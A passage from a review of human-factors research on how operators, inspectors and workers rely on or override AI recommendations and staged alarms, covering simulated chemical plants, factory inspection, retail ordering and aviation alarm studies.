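The results support letting operators experience wrong recommendations in a simulator before they use the software on real equipment. A warning alone was not enough, since all the students had received one. This training would probably need repeating, because neither experiment followed people for more than a few days.

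### AI recommendations in a simulated chemical control room

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic recommendation system. Their simulated plant produces formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 possible alarms, some irrelevant to the problem at hand. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many taking a master's in chemical engineering. All could consult procedures on a screen, and 25 also had a box with recommendations from an AI system.

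The AI system contained a model of how parts of the plant should behave. If the automatic controls were on but the nitrogen flow was too low, for example, the model searched for a fault that would explain the mismatch. It then predicted the effects of possible actions over the next ten minutes and chose those with the best expected outcome, given the likelihood and cost of accidents. The box listed the recommended actions, the suspected fault and its possible consequences. Mietkiewicz and colleagues do not mention a confidence rating or an expiry time on the recommendations.

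Many of the actions needed a number, such as a new flow rate. The model could only give a range, so a separate program, trained by trial and error on the simulated plant, chose an exact value. The box displayed that value only if it fell inside the model's range. In one case the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the recommended value was 5.6.

Each participant faced three problems. In one, the automatic control of pressure in the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup while reducing the pump's power. The hardest was a cooling fault that the participant could not repair from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor and stop the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the fault.

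The table gives average times in seconds. Reaction time is the time until the first switch from automatic to manual control, and response time is the time until the correct adjustment.

| Problem | Reaction time without AI | Reaction time with AI | Response time without AI | Response time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control failure | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply failure | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
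| Cooling fault | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group reacted significantly faster to both nitrogen problems, but it made adjustments significantly faster only when the main supply failed. For the cooling fault, neither reaction nor adjustment times differed significantly between the groups. Their overall performance ratings did not differ either.

Reaction times varied widely between participants. With the AI, the standard deviation in the pressure problem was 131 seconds, larger than the average. Since times cannot be negative, this implies that many participants reacted very quickly and a few took much longer. Some of the slower ones may have ignored the recommendations or checked them against the procedures first.

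*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, although it reports 47 participants in total. The AI could identify a developing fault before any alarm sounded, so some of the time saved may have come from the earlier warning rather than the recommended action. Consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were similar in the two groups, so faster reactions did not clearly lead to safer outcomes.

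### Workload and awareness of the plant

The effect on workload was smaller than the summary in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' article suggests. Participants rated six aspects of workload after each problem, and the combined score did not differ between the groups. Only frustration was significantly lower with the AI. Heart rates were also somewhat lower, but this result was borderline significant and came from only 31 people.

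The researchers measured situation awareness, meaning a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next, through self-ratings after each problem and questions during it. The groups' self-ratings did not differ significantly, but the AI group scored significantly lower overall on the questions. The questions are probably the better measure, because people may not notice that they understand less. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that awareness increased with the AI, but their own comparison of the groups shows the opposite.

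Eye-tracking data from Abbas and colleagues fit this pattern. During a critical alarm, participants with the AI looked more at its recommendations and less at the procedures. The procedures covered troubleshooting, control actions and an evaluation of the result. The AI's shorter version kept only the necessary actions, so a participant who used it could skip the troubleshooting, the stage where an operator would be most likely to discover a wrong diagnosis.

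*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger comparison in the same simulated plant, with 92 volunteers in four equal groups. The groups had different combinations of paper, on-screen and AI-based procedures, with or without colours marking alarm priority. Participants with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated the support from their procedures slightly higher than the others did. These ratings are opinions about the tools, and the article leaves the effects on performance to later analysis.

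### Why the control room results do not measure over-reliance

Neither Mietkiewicz and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues describe giving participants deliberately wrong advice, but some of the AI's early recommendations failed. When the main nitrogen supply broke down, the AI first attributed the fault to a control valve, then corrected this about ten seconds later. In the cooling problem, its initial advice to adjust the water flow by hand did not work, and it then recommended that the operator call the supervisor. The researchers did not report how many participants accepted these recommendations without checking, or how many would have persisted with them if the AI had not changed its advice.

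Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance may explain the lower awareness scores. This is plausible, and the life-support experiments show how someone with a poor grasp of the data can accept a wrong diagnosis. But lower awareness is only a risk factor, because a person who understands little about the plant can still follow correct advice without making an error.

In one measure, Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended values as optimal and counted any departure from them as error. This measure would have rewarded over-reliance, because a participant who exactly copied a dangerous recommendation would have received a perfect score. Participants who followed the values closely tended to recover the plant faster, as expected when the advice is good.

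Participants found it harder to follow the AI precisely when many alarms arrived at once. Abbas and colleagues suggest that such situations may call for full automation or for people to work without the AI. Choosing full automation would require evidence that the AI's advice is reliable during alarm floods, and participants' difficulty in following the advice is not evidence of that.

Trust ratings would not reliably show who followed the advice. One participant relied on the procedures instead of the AI and failed to manage the plant, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as regret at not having used the advice.

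The study could have measured acceptance of wrong advice directly by including one wrong recommendation near the end of the session and giving the same problem to the group without AI. With 25 participants, the estimate would still be rough. If ten accepted the wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 59%.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong highlights in factory inspection

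On a production line, software can photograph each product, classify it as defective or not, and highlight the area that led to the result. The inspector then checks the result against the product or the photograph. An inspector could complete this check for every item and still miss a defect, in the same way that the students missed the low nitrogen flow.

Wrong verdicts may also be much rarer than in the life-support experiments. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are defective, and the software catches 45 of these and passes all the sound products. It clears 955 products, five of them wrongly, so one clearance in 191 is wrong, compared with one diagnosis in 19 in the first life-support experiment.

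Highlights can mislead inspectors even when the verdict is right. If the software correctly reports a crack but highlights the wrong area, an inspector who looks only there will find nothing and may reject the verdict, which is neglect. If the software reports a defect in a sound product, highlighting a harmless mark could persuade an inspector to believe the false report. An experiment therefore has to vary the verdict and the highlight separately to find out which causes the errors.

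## Ignoring and overriding correct advice

Inspectors and operators can also make the opposite mistake and overrule software that is right. They may have seen too many false alarms, the advice may take extra work to carry out, or they may trust their own judgement more. They may also know something about the plant that the software has no data on, in which case they can be right to override a recommendation. An override therefore counts as neglect only if the advice was right.

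### Factory workers who overruled correct results

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested an inspection aid with 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. The workers had 13.8 years' experience on average. Each inspected the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. An AI system scored every image from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly sound). The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was.

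All the workers saw the score and a picture of a board without defects. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting the area where a defect seemed most likely.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Defective boards that workers missed | 18.0% | 7.0% |
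| Sound boards that workers rejected | about 4.8% | about 0.4% |
| Average of the two error rates | 11.4% | 3.7% |

The rejection rates for defect-free boards are calculated from the other published figures. Based on the same figures, the AI alone would have made about five errors in 200 images. Workers who saw only the score made about 13, nearly all by overruling a correct prediction, while workers with the heatmap made about three.

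The AI alone missed 7.1% of defects and rejected about 1.7% of non-defective boards. Adding a worker who saw only the score therefore increased both kinds of error. A company can't assume that adding a human reviewer as a safeguard will improve results.

The heatmap probably helped because it gave workers something specific to check. Both groups spent about five seconds on each image. Without a heatmap, a worker had to search the whole board in that time, and might miss a real defect or mistake a harmless mark for one.

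In the researchers' second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions that the radiologists followed from 72.4% to 82.1%, but the share of wrong predictions they overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. Each radiologist saw only about five wrong predictions, so the fall may be due to chance, or heatmaps may have made wrong advice more persuasive.

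The factory experiment is closer to industrial work than most of the research, since it copied a real job and tested the people who do it. But defects were more common than in their normal job, and the workers could compare each board with a picture of a sound one. A control room operator may have no such quick way to check a recommended pressure. The benefit also depends on good explanations. In an earlier experiment that Senoner and colleagues mention, some explanations were deliberately biased, and accuracy improved by only 1.5 percentage points.

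### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The factory AI was right about 97% of the time, but many industrial alarms are mostly false. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, explain that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so alarms go off for small deviations that are often harmless. After enough false alarms, people may respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

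The four alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues, with 256 students in total, show how much this effect depends on the rest of the job. The table covers students whose alarms were false at least half the time.

| Experiment | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Students who ignored most alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No check possible | 1 | 16 of 35 ignored at least 90% |
| 2 | About 8 seconds | 1 | 2 of the 32 with the least reliable alarms ignored over half |
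| 3 | About 14 seconds | 1 | 3 of 36 ignored over 80% |
| 4 | About 8 seconds | 2 | 3 of the 12 with the least reliable alarms ignored over 90% |

In the first experiment, ignoring alarms was often sensible. When only one alarm in ten was true, a run of 100 containers included about five faulty ones and produced about 42 alarms, of which four were true. A student who ignored all 42 therefore made 38 correct decisions but let four detected faults through. Telling operators of such a system to take alarms more seriously would mostly produce needless repairs.

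The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check the alarms, and returned mainly when a third task kept them busy. A plant that wants its operators to investigate weak alarms should therefore consider their other work as well as the alarms. Manzey and colleagues recommend data that operators can check easily and a moderate workload. Another proposed remedy is to stage alerts so that operators can see which alarms are more likely to be true.

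False alarms did not seem to make the students doubt the system's green lights. In the first experiment, the three groups whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time almost never intervened when the light was green, even though their alarms differed greatly in reliability. Some other experiments have found that false alarms reduce reliance on all-clear signals too.

Missed faults had a stronger effect on checking. In the second experiment, students whose green lights were right 98% of the time checked almost none of them, while those whose green lights were right 93% of the time checked about 40%. With the third task, students in the 93% condition checked only about 9%, so a busy operator may stop looking for the faults that an alarm system misses.

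These students worked for half an hour or less, with a check that was never wrong. A plant operator may have seen the same false alarm for years, and checking it may mean calling a colleague in the field. Both differences would probably strengthen the cry-wolf effect. However, missing a fault in a real plant has more serious consequences than losing a few points.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

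One theory is that people follow an aid only if their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 80 students at Tel Aviv University. The students used the lengths of bars in a picture to judge whether products were faulty. They worked first alone and then with an aid, which was right 90% of the time for some students and 70% for others. In both stages, half of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

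The researchers reported sensitivity, a statistic for how well someone separates faulty products from sound ones. The table converts the averages into approximate percentages of correct decisions, assuming that students made both kinds of error equally often.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 81% | 81% |
| Student with the 90% aid | 84% | 89% |
| Student with the 70% aid | 79% | 79% |

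Without feedback, students with the better aid did not perform significantly better than students working alone, although they could have reached 90% by following it every time. Feedback closed most of this gap. Students with the worse aid should have ignored it, but they followed some of its advice and did worse than they would have alone, and feedback did nothing to correct this.

The results do not support the theory. Students' confidence in their unaided work did not predict how much they used the aid. Trust weakly predicted how readily they followed the aid's advice to let a product pass (a correlation of 0.31), but not how readily they followed its advice to remove one.

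Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a teammate, and so feel that they should contribute to the decision themselves but also accept some of the aid's advice. This would explain why the students made too little use of the good aid and too much use of the poor one. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. If it is right, a company might reduce neglect by specifying which decisions belong to the operator and which to the software.

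The students received immediate feedback on each of 200 decisions. A plant can rarely provide this, because an operator who rejects a recommendation may never find out what it would have done. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which the decision-maker sees how well a machine performed only after choosing to act. A sceptic who keeps rejecting the advice therefore gets no evidence that could change their mind. A plant could provide that evidence by testing a sample of rejected recommendations in a simulator and showing operators the results.

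People sometimes reject advice even when they know it is better than their own judgement. *Barriers to AI Adoption* found that workers followed an AI less when an evaluator could see them doing so. In a similar experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that concern about how relying on AI looks reduced the use of recommendations by 4.5 percentage points and accuracy by 2.7 points. Those figures imply that participants replaced advice they knew to be 85% accurate with answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time. More evidence of the software's accuracy would not solve this problem, since the participants already knew how accurate it was.

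### Advice that takes extra work

An operator may agree with a recommendation and still not have time to carry it out. DeepMind (2018), Google's AI company, describes this problem among operators who received AI recommendations for cooling Google's data centres. The operators said they had learned some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. DeepMind then moved to closed-loop control, in which a local control system checks each action against its own safety limits and then makes the change.

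This is a company's account of its own product, and it includes no override rate. Of the evidence on the effect of extra work, it is still the closest to process control. A plant that wants operators to still be able to reject advice could automate only the steps after they approve it, as Kelvin's platform does in open loop.

Few override rates have been published for refineries, mines and maintenance teams. Larger field studies cover people doing their real jobs in warehouses and shops. That work is less like process control, and a badly chosen box or a poorly stocked shelf does far less harm than the wrong pressure in a vessel.

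At Alibaba's warehouses in China, packers get instructions from software on which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. They sometimes departed because they had information that gave them a better solution than the software's, and at other times because they were unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions exactly.

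The researchers trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share of targeted packages that packers switched to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time for targeted packages fell by 4.5%. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) report in another summary of the study that it covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018.

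Overrides fell here because the researchers changed the advice. For many packages, the software presumably now recommended a box that packers would have fetched anyway. The change was useful because packing became quicker, but the packers may have been no more willing to follow advice than before. The same explanation may apply when a plant's acceptance rate rises after a software update.

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) describes a field experiment with a Japanese company that stocks drinks vending machines. Each week, an algorithm chose the products for each machine. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), the algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers, on average, did not follow it. Kawaguchi's abstract describes the workers as reluctant but gives no override rate.

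The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but the main reason they gave for not following the advice was the extra work, according to another HKUST summary. High-performing workers were more likely to ignore the advice, perhaps because they were overconfident or because they knew things about their machines that the algorithm's data didn't show. When the algorithm started from workers' own sales forecasts, workers became somewhat more willing to follow its advice, and high performers were more likely to follow it than other workers.

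Workers who did adopt the vending algorithm avoided using it on the busiest machines. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* describes a similar choice by sales staff at an online education company, who often used a new matching algorithm only on low-quality leads. If operators also accept recommendations only where little is at stake, the record of accepted recommendations will understate how valuable the software could be. Their caution may still be reasonable while the software is new.

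### Orders that managers moved or changed

People can also accept a recommendation in part, or too late. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007), in *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers systematically changed the software's suggested orders and brought some of them forward. The researchers suggest that managers may think the software is wrong, or may have incentives other than its goal of minimising cost. For example, a manager who has to find staff to fill the shelves may prefer a delivery on a quiet day.

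*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a talk abstract about a field experiment in stores, reports that managers postponed orders when the software recommended them and rushed to order when it did not. When they did follow a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity. Neither abstract gives an overall override rate or quantifies the losses. Acceptance records can also understate neglect, because an order placed late may look like an accepted recommendation even if the shelf was empty in the meantime.

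The managers in the second study departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was most precise, which is when following them would have helped most. They were more willing to follow them when demand was hard to forecast. According to the abstract, managers seem to trust their own judgement on easy decisions and turn to the software for difficult ones.

In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers found that planners largely neglected the proposals of material requirements planning (MRP) software, which works out what a company needs to make or buy, and when. They did so even though the software's model represented their situation adequately, and they neglected more proposals when the planning problem was complex.

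Difficulty may have different effects in the two jobs. Uncertain demand could make a store manager doubt their own forecast, while a complex production plan could make a planner doubt that the software had accounted for everything. The studies did not test this explanation. Plant operators may not use advice most where it is most accurate, so an average acceptance rate may not show whether they are ignoring the best recommendations.

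### Overrides based on local knowledge

Local knowledge can matter a great deal in a security operations centre, where analysts look for attacks on an organisation's computers. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an AI assistant at one such centre drafted reports on 108 alerts and recommended what to do about each. The analysts kept at least part of the text in 98 reports, but in 34 they deleted the recommended action and advised doing nothing. These were 24 of the 40 alerts that the AI classed as uncertain and 10 of the 30 it classed as malicious.

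Analysts could settle some alerts because they knew from experience how often harmless events of that kind occurred at their organisation. The AI had no tool for looking this up. A plant operator might similarly know that a pressure always jumps when a neighbouring unit starts up.

The analysts never added an action or made one stronger. This could mean that the assistant recommends too much or that the analysts wanted to save work, so these deletions don't prove the analysts were right. Plants face the same difficulty when they judge whether an override was correct.

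Some rejections have little to do with accuracy. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) analysed 9,370 suggestions that customer support staff rejected over four days. An estimated 37.2% of the rejections came from staff preferences or optional steps. If developers treated every rejection as evidence of bad advice, they would train the software partly on these preferences. Asking operators to choose a reason when they reject a recommendation would help separate these cases.

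An operator might ignore an alert to test it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a plant operator who receives an alert to replace a pump. The operator has a spare ready and lets the old pump run to see whether the prediction is correct. If the pump then fails, the operator has ignored a correct alert, but the delay may have done little harm and provided useful information about the software. The same choice would be reckless if a failure could injure someone.

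Local knowledge can be more useful if people can add it to the software's calculation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes Kesavan and colleagues' field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops, where letting people adjust an ordering algorithm's input forecasts raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little past data or large suppliers. An industrial equivalent would be to let an operator mark a sensor as faulty and have the software calculate a new recommendation. This would use the operator's knowledge and keep the rest of the software's analysis.

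But people often misjudge when their own knowledge matters. In three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, described in the same article, participants predicted demand with help from an algorithm. They tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had valuable private information. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something important that it did not use, and not closely enough when they had nothing to add.

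Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced this error. A plant could do the same by listing the sensors, maintenance records and other data behind each recommendation. An operator who knows that a colleague replaced a valve that morning could then check whether the data included the replacement.

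## Alerts graded by likelihood in simulated chemical plants

An operator with no local knowledge about an alert has to judge it by the display. A conventional alarm is either on or off, so a reading just over the limit produces the same red light as one far beyond it. A staged alert, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, has three or more levels, such as normal, warning and alarm, and a higher level means a real problem is more likely.

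A staged alert's level is a simple form of displayed confidence, and the experiments in simulated chemical plants are the closest industrial evidence on how people use it. The evidence is not a perfect match for confidence ratings on recommendations, because a staged alert shows how likely a fault is, while a rating concerns whether a proposed change is right. An operator could be sure that a pump is failing and still doubt the speed recommended for it.

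### How a second threshold splits an alarm

A detector typically gives each item a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold is usually low, so many of these alarms are false. If a second, higher threshold is added, only scores above it produce an alarm, and scores between the two thresholds produce a warning.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarm systems with two, three and four stages, counting the green "all clear" light as a stage. They used the same chemical plant simulation as the earlier alarm experiments, in which participants decide whether to repair containers while also ordering chemicals. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Each system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and the published predictive values imply that about 29 were true. The table shows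 how each system divided the 68 alerts.

| System | Alert | Number | True | False | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 29 | 39 | 0.43 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 | 0.18 |

The detector finds the same 29 faults and misses the same one in every row. The extra thresholds only pass on information that the two-stage alarm discards. Because the 68 alerts are also the same, a more reliable red light necessarily leaves the remaining warnings less reliable as a group.

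Whether the split is useful depends on the break-even probability. Participants lost two points for repairing a sound container and two for letting a faulty one pass, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more than 50% likely to be faulty. With two stages, the best policy was to ignore all 68 alerts, which meant missing 30 faults. With three stages, the best policy was to answer every red alert and no yellow ones, which meant 18 wrong decisions (two unnecessary repairs and 16 missed faults). With four stages, the amber alerts were exactly 50% likely to signal a real fault, so the best possible result was still 18 wrong decisions.

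The answer changes if a missed fault costs four times as much as an unnecessary repair. The break-even probability is then 20%, and alerts of both colours in the three-stage system are more likely than that to be true, so an operator should answer every alert, whatever its colour. The four-stage system is useful here because its yellow alerts are only 18% likely to be true. Choosing the thresholds therefore requires knowing the costs of both errors.

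### Staged alerts with and without a check

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, had already compared two-stage and three-stage alerts with almost the same predictive values. Their 60 participants (average age 27) worked in four groups. Two groups had to decide from the light alone, while the other two could open a picture of the container that always showed whether it was faulty.

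| Alert | Answered, no check possible | Answered without checking, check possible | Checked, check possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage alarm | 70% | 1% | 92% |
| Three-stage alarm | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Three-stage warning | 31% | 1% | 92% |

Without a check, participants ignored almost a third of the ordinary alarms, an example of the cry-wolf effect. The three-stage system moved this effect to the warnings, where ignoring an alert is more often correct. Participants answered fewer alerts overall with three stages, about 47%.

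When a check was possible, people with the three-stage alarm followed the three-zone rule fairly closely, checking the doubtful alerts and accepting most of the likely ones without checking. The percentages work out to about 63 checks per 100 containers with the ordinary alarm and 54 with the staged one. Both groups made few wrong decisions about the containers, and staging the alerts did not reduce these errors further because the check already removed all the uncertainty.

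Participants also did better on the second task with three alert stages than with two, completing significantly more chemical orders whether or not they could check. According to the article's abstract, access to the check reduced ordering only in the two-stage group, but the researchers' test of whether its effect differed between the groups was far from significant.

Participants trusted the staged system more, although both systems used the same detector. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people count a false alarm as an error but are more forgiving of a false warning, because a warning meant only that the product was "possibly" outside its limits. A vendor could exploit this by relabelling weak alarms as warnings, so higher trust after such a change is not evidence of a better detector.

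When people can check alerts, the benefit of staged alerts may depend on how easy checking is. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, ran two further studies in which people could check alerts. When checking was made harder, staged alerts no longer had any advantage over two-stage alarms. Changing the proportions of warnings and alarms did not affect performance either. The loss of the advantage is somewhat surprising, because avoiding an unnecessary check saves more time when each check takes longer. Staged alerts may therefore help less in plants, where checks are often slow.

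### Two, three and four stages compared

In the experiment with four stages, 44 master's students (average age 26) had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container and could not make any checks. The messages expressed the detector's confidence in words. A yellow light meant that the molecular weight was "potentially too high", an amber light "probably too high" and a red light "too high". As in the earlier alarm experiments, the students practised with feedback before the researchers told them the true predictive values.

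On average, students with two stages answered 38 of the 68 alarms. Those with three stages answered all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. Those with four answered all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and one of the 34 yellow ones. The total number of alerts answered did not differ significantly between the groups.

These averages can be used to estimate each kind of error. Students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, so their repairs should include both in the proportions given by the predictive value. For example, 12 yellow alerts in the three-stage system would include about 3.5 true and 8.5 false alerts. The estimate also assumes that students made no repairs when the light was green.

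| System | Unnecessary repairs | Missed faults | All wrong decisions | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 22 | 14 | 36 | 30 |
| Three stages | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23 | 18 |
| Four stages | 9 | 10 | 19 | 18 |

The estimates agree with Wiczorek and colleagues' statistical tests. Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer again with four. The three- and four-stage systems both significantly reduced unnecessary repairs, but neither significantly reduced missed faults, which matter more for safety.

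Unnecessary repairs fell because the three-stage system marked 37 of the 39 false alerts yellow. Students answered 56% of all alerts when every alert looked the same, but only 23% of the yellow ones. Across the 37 false yellow alerts, that difference alone avoids about 12 unnecessary repairs.

The number of missed faults hardly fell, because students applied the same caution to true alerts. Of the 29 detected faults, 14 were in the red group and 15 in the yellow. With the two-stage alarm, students would have repaired about eight in each group. With three stages, they repaired all 14 in the red group but only three or four in the yellow. This was about six more red faults and about five fewer yellow ones.

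The earlier experiment probably followed the same pattern. According to the article's discussion, staged alerts reduced both kinds of error, but the response rates imply that missed faults rose from about 10 with two stages to 11 or 12 with three, while unnecessary repairs fell from about 27 to 13.

Misses may have fallen in the four-stage group even though the result was not significant. A drop from 14 to 10 would be useful in a plant, and groups of about 15 students may be too small to detect it. But students would have missed only one fault if they had answered every alert, so with all three systems they failed to repair many faults that the detector had found.

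The benefit for the second task did not reappear, as students completed about the same number of orders in all three groups. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the two-stage group answered fewer alarms than its counterpart in the earlier experiment (about 55% compared with 70%), so staged alerts could save less time.

Using more than four alert stages may not help. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five stages with 48 participants. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but five stages were not significantly better than four.

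### A stricter alarm with only two stages

Students using the four-stage alarm seemed to treat yellow alerts like green lights and many amber alerts like red ones. In effect, they may have been using a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold. If so, a plant could get the same benefit by raising the threshold of its existing alarm, without asking operators to learn more colours.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this with 60 students in *Do we really need more stages?* (2019). Three groups used the same kinds of alert as before. A fourth used a stricter two-stage alarm, which turned red only when the four-stage system would have turned amber or red, and 69% of its alarms were correct. The students could not check the alerts, and the researchers again told them how often each light was right.

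Everyone with the strict alarm responded to nearly every red light and almost never intervened when the light was green. They all missed the same number of faults and made the same number of unnecessary repairs. They missed significantly fewer faults than any other group, even though their alarm missed more. They were also the best at telling faulty containers from sound ones.

The published thresholds imply that the strict alarm caught about 23 of the 30 faults and raised 11 false alarms. Students who followed it exactly would therefore make about 18 wrong decisions, the same as the best possible result with three or four stages, without having to work out a policy for each colour.

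The four-stage system helped students separate faulty containers from sound ones significantly better than the ordinary alarm did, but the three-stage system did not. Ten of the 14 students with four stages ignored at least 90% of the yellow alerts, and half answered at least 90% of the amber ones. This supports the idea that many of them were treating the system as a simpler one, though they did less well than students whose alarm was already simplified.

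Zirk and colleagues still recommend four stages as a compromise, because few designers would accept an alarm that deliberately leaves more faults unreported. That objection is strong where misses are very costly. If a missed fault costs ten times as much as an unnecessary repair, following the strict alarm costs as much as 81 unnecessary repairs (11 repairs plus 7 misses at 10 each). Answering every alarm from the ordinary system costs as much as 49 (39 repairs plus 1 miss at 10). The strict alarm is then better only if operators would otherwise ignore many of the ordinary alarms.

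The comparison also depends on whether operators can check for a fault before making a repair. An operator who checked all 68 ordinary alerts could repair 29 of the 30 faults and make no unnecessary repairs. The strict alarm would not prompt the operator to check the seven faults whose readings were below its threshold. If a fault develops slowly, however, a higher threshold may only delay the alarm, since the reading will eventually pass it.

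Another option is to let operators set the threshold themselves. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010) describes an experiment in which every group chose poor settings, although people came closest to the best setting when they knew the predictive values. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) identifies two obstacles. Users react strongly to false alarms, and they have difficulty collecting the information a good setting requires. Operators who raise a threshold to stop nuisance alarms may never learn which faults they have hidden. Engineers with access to fault records are probably better placed to choose the threshold.

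### When staged alerts reduce missed faults

An aviation experiment found a much clearer reduction in missed problems. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), 30 students did a simulated flying task with alarms about two engines. Each student used both an ordinary alarm system and a staged one. The ordinary system produced 18 true alarms and 82 false ones. The staged system divided the same total into 84 low-likelihood alarms, 5% of them true, and 16 high-likelihood alarms, 88% of them true.

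Students responded to 80% of true alarms with the staged system, compared with 56% with the ordinary one, and to 27% of false alarms, compared with 54%. The gain for true alarms was larger when the flying task was harder. Responding meant opening a display of engine data, not making a repair. Ignoring a true alarm lost students three times as many points as opening the display for a false one.

A difference in detector quality partly reconciles the two sets of results. In the aviation experiment, 14 of the 18 real problems produced a high-likelihood alarm, while in the chemical plant only 14 of the 29 detected faults produced a red light. A second threshold can reduce misses if the detector is good enough to score most real faults above it. The chemical plant's detector was weaker, so about half of the detected faults ended up among the warnings that people learn to ignore.

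The aviation students may have responded to urgency as well as likelihood. The high-likelihood alarm was red, carried the word "DANGER" and had a higher-pitched tone, while the other alarm was yellow and carried the word "WARNING".

Staged alerts also seem to be more useful when problems are rare. In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) tested 40 students in a similar flying task. When the probability of an engine malfunction was 10%, staging the alarms raised the accuracy of students' responses from 0.51 to 0.77, where 0.5 is roughly chance. At 90%, accuracy was 0.50 with either system. Students at 90% responded to virtually every alarm, which is sensible when nearly all alarms are true, so grading the alarms didn't help. This is encouraging for industry, where serious faults are usually rare.

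### Conflicting results from a cockpit and a nuclear simulator

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no general benefit from adding a third "maybe" level for near conflicts to two-level alerts. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a simple version of flying, while watching a display for aircraft that would pass within three miles.

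Overall, the pilots did not detect conflicts faster or more accurately with three alert levels. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% higher with the staged alert. In the second, staged visual alerts slowed their responses when tracking was difficult. This is the opposite of the aviation result above, where staged alarms helped most under heavy workload.

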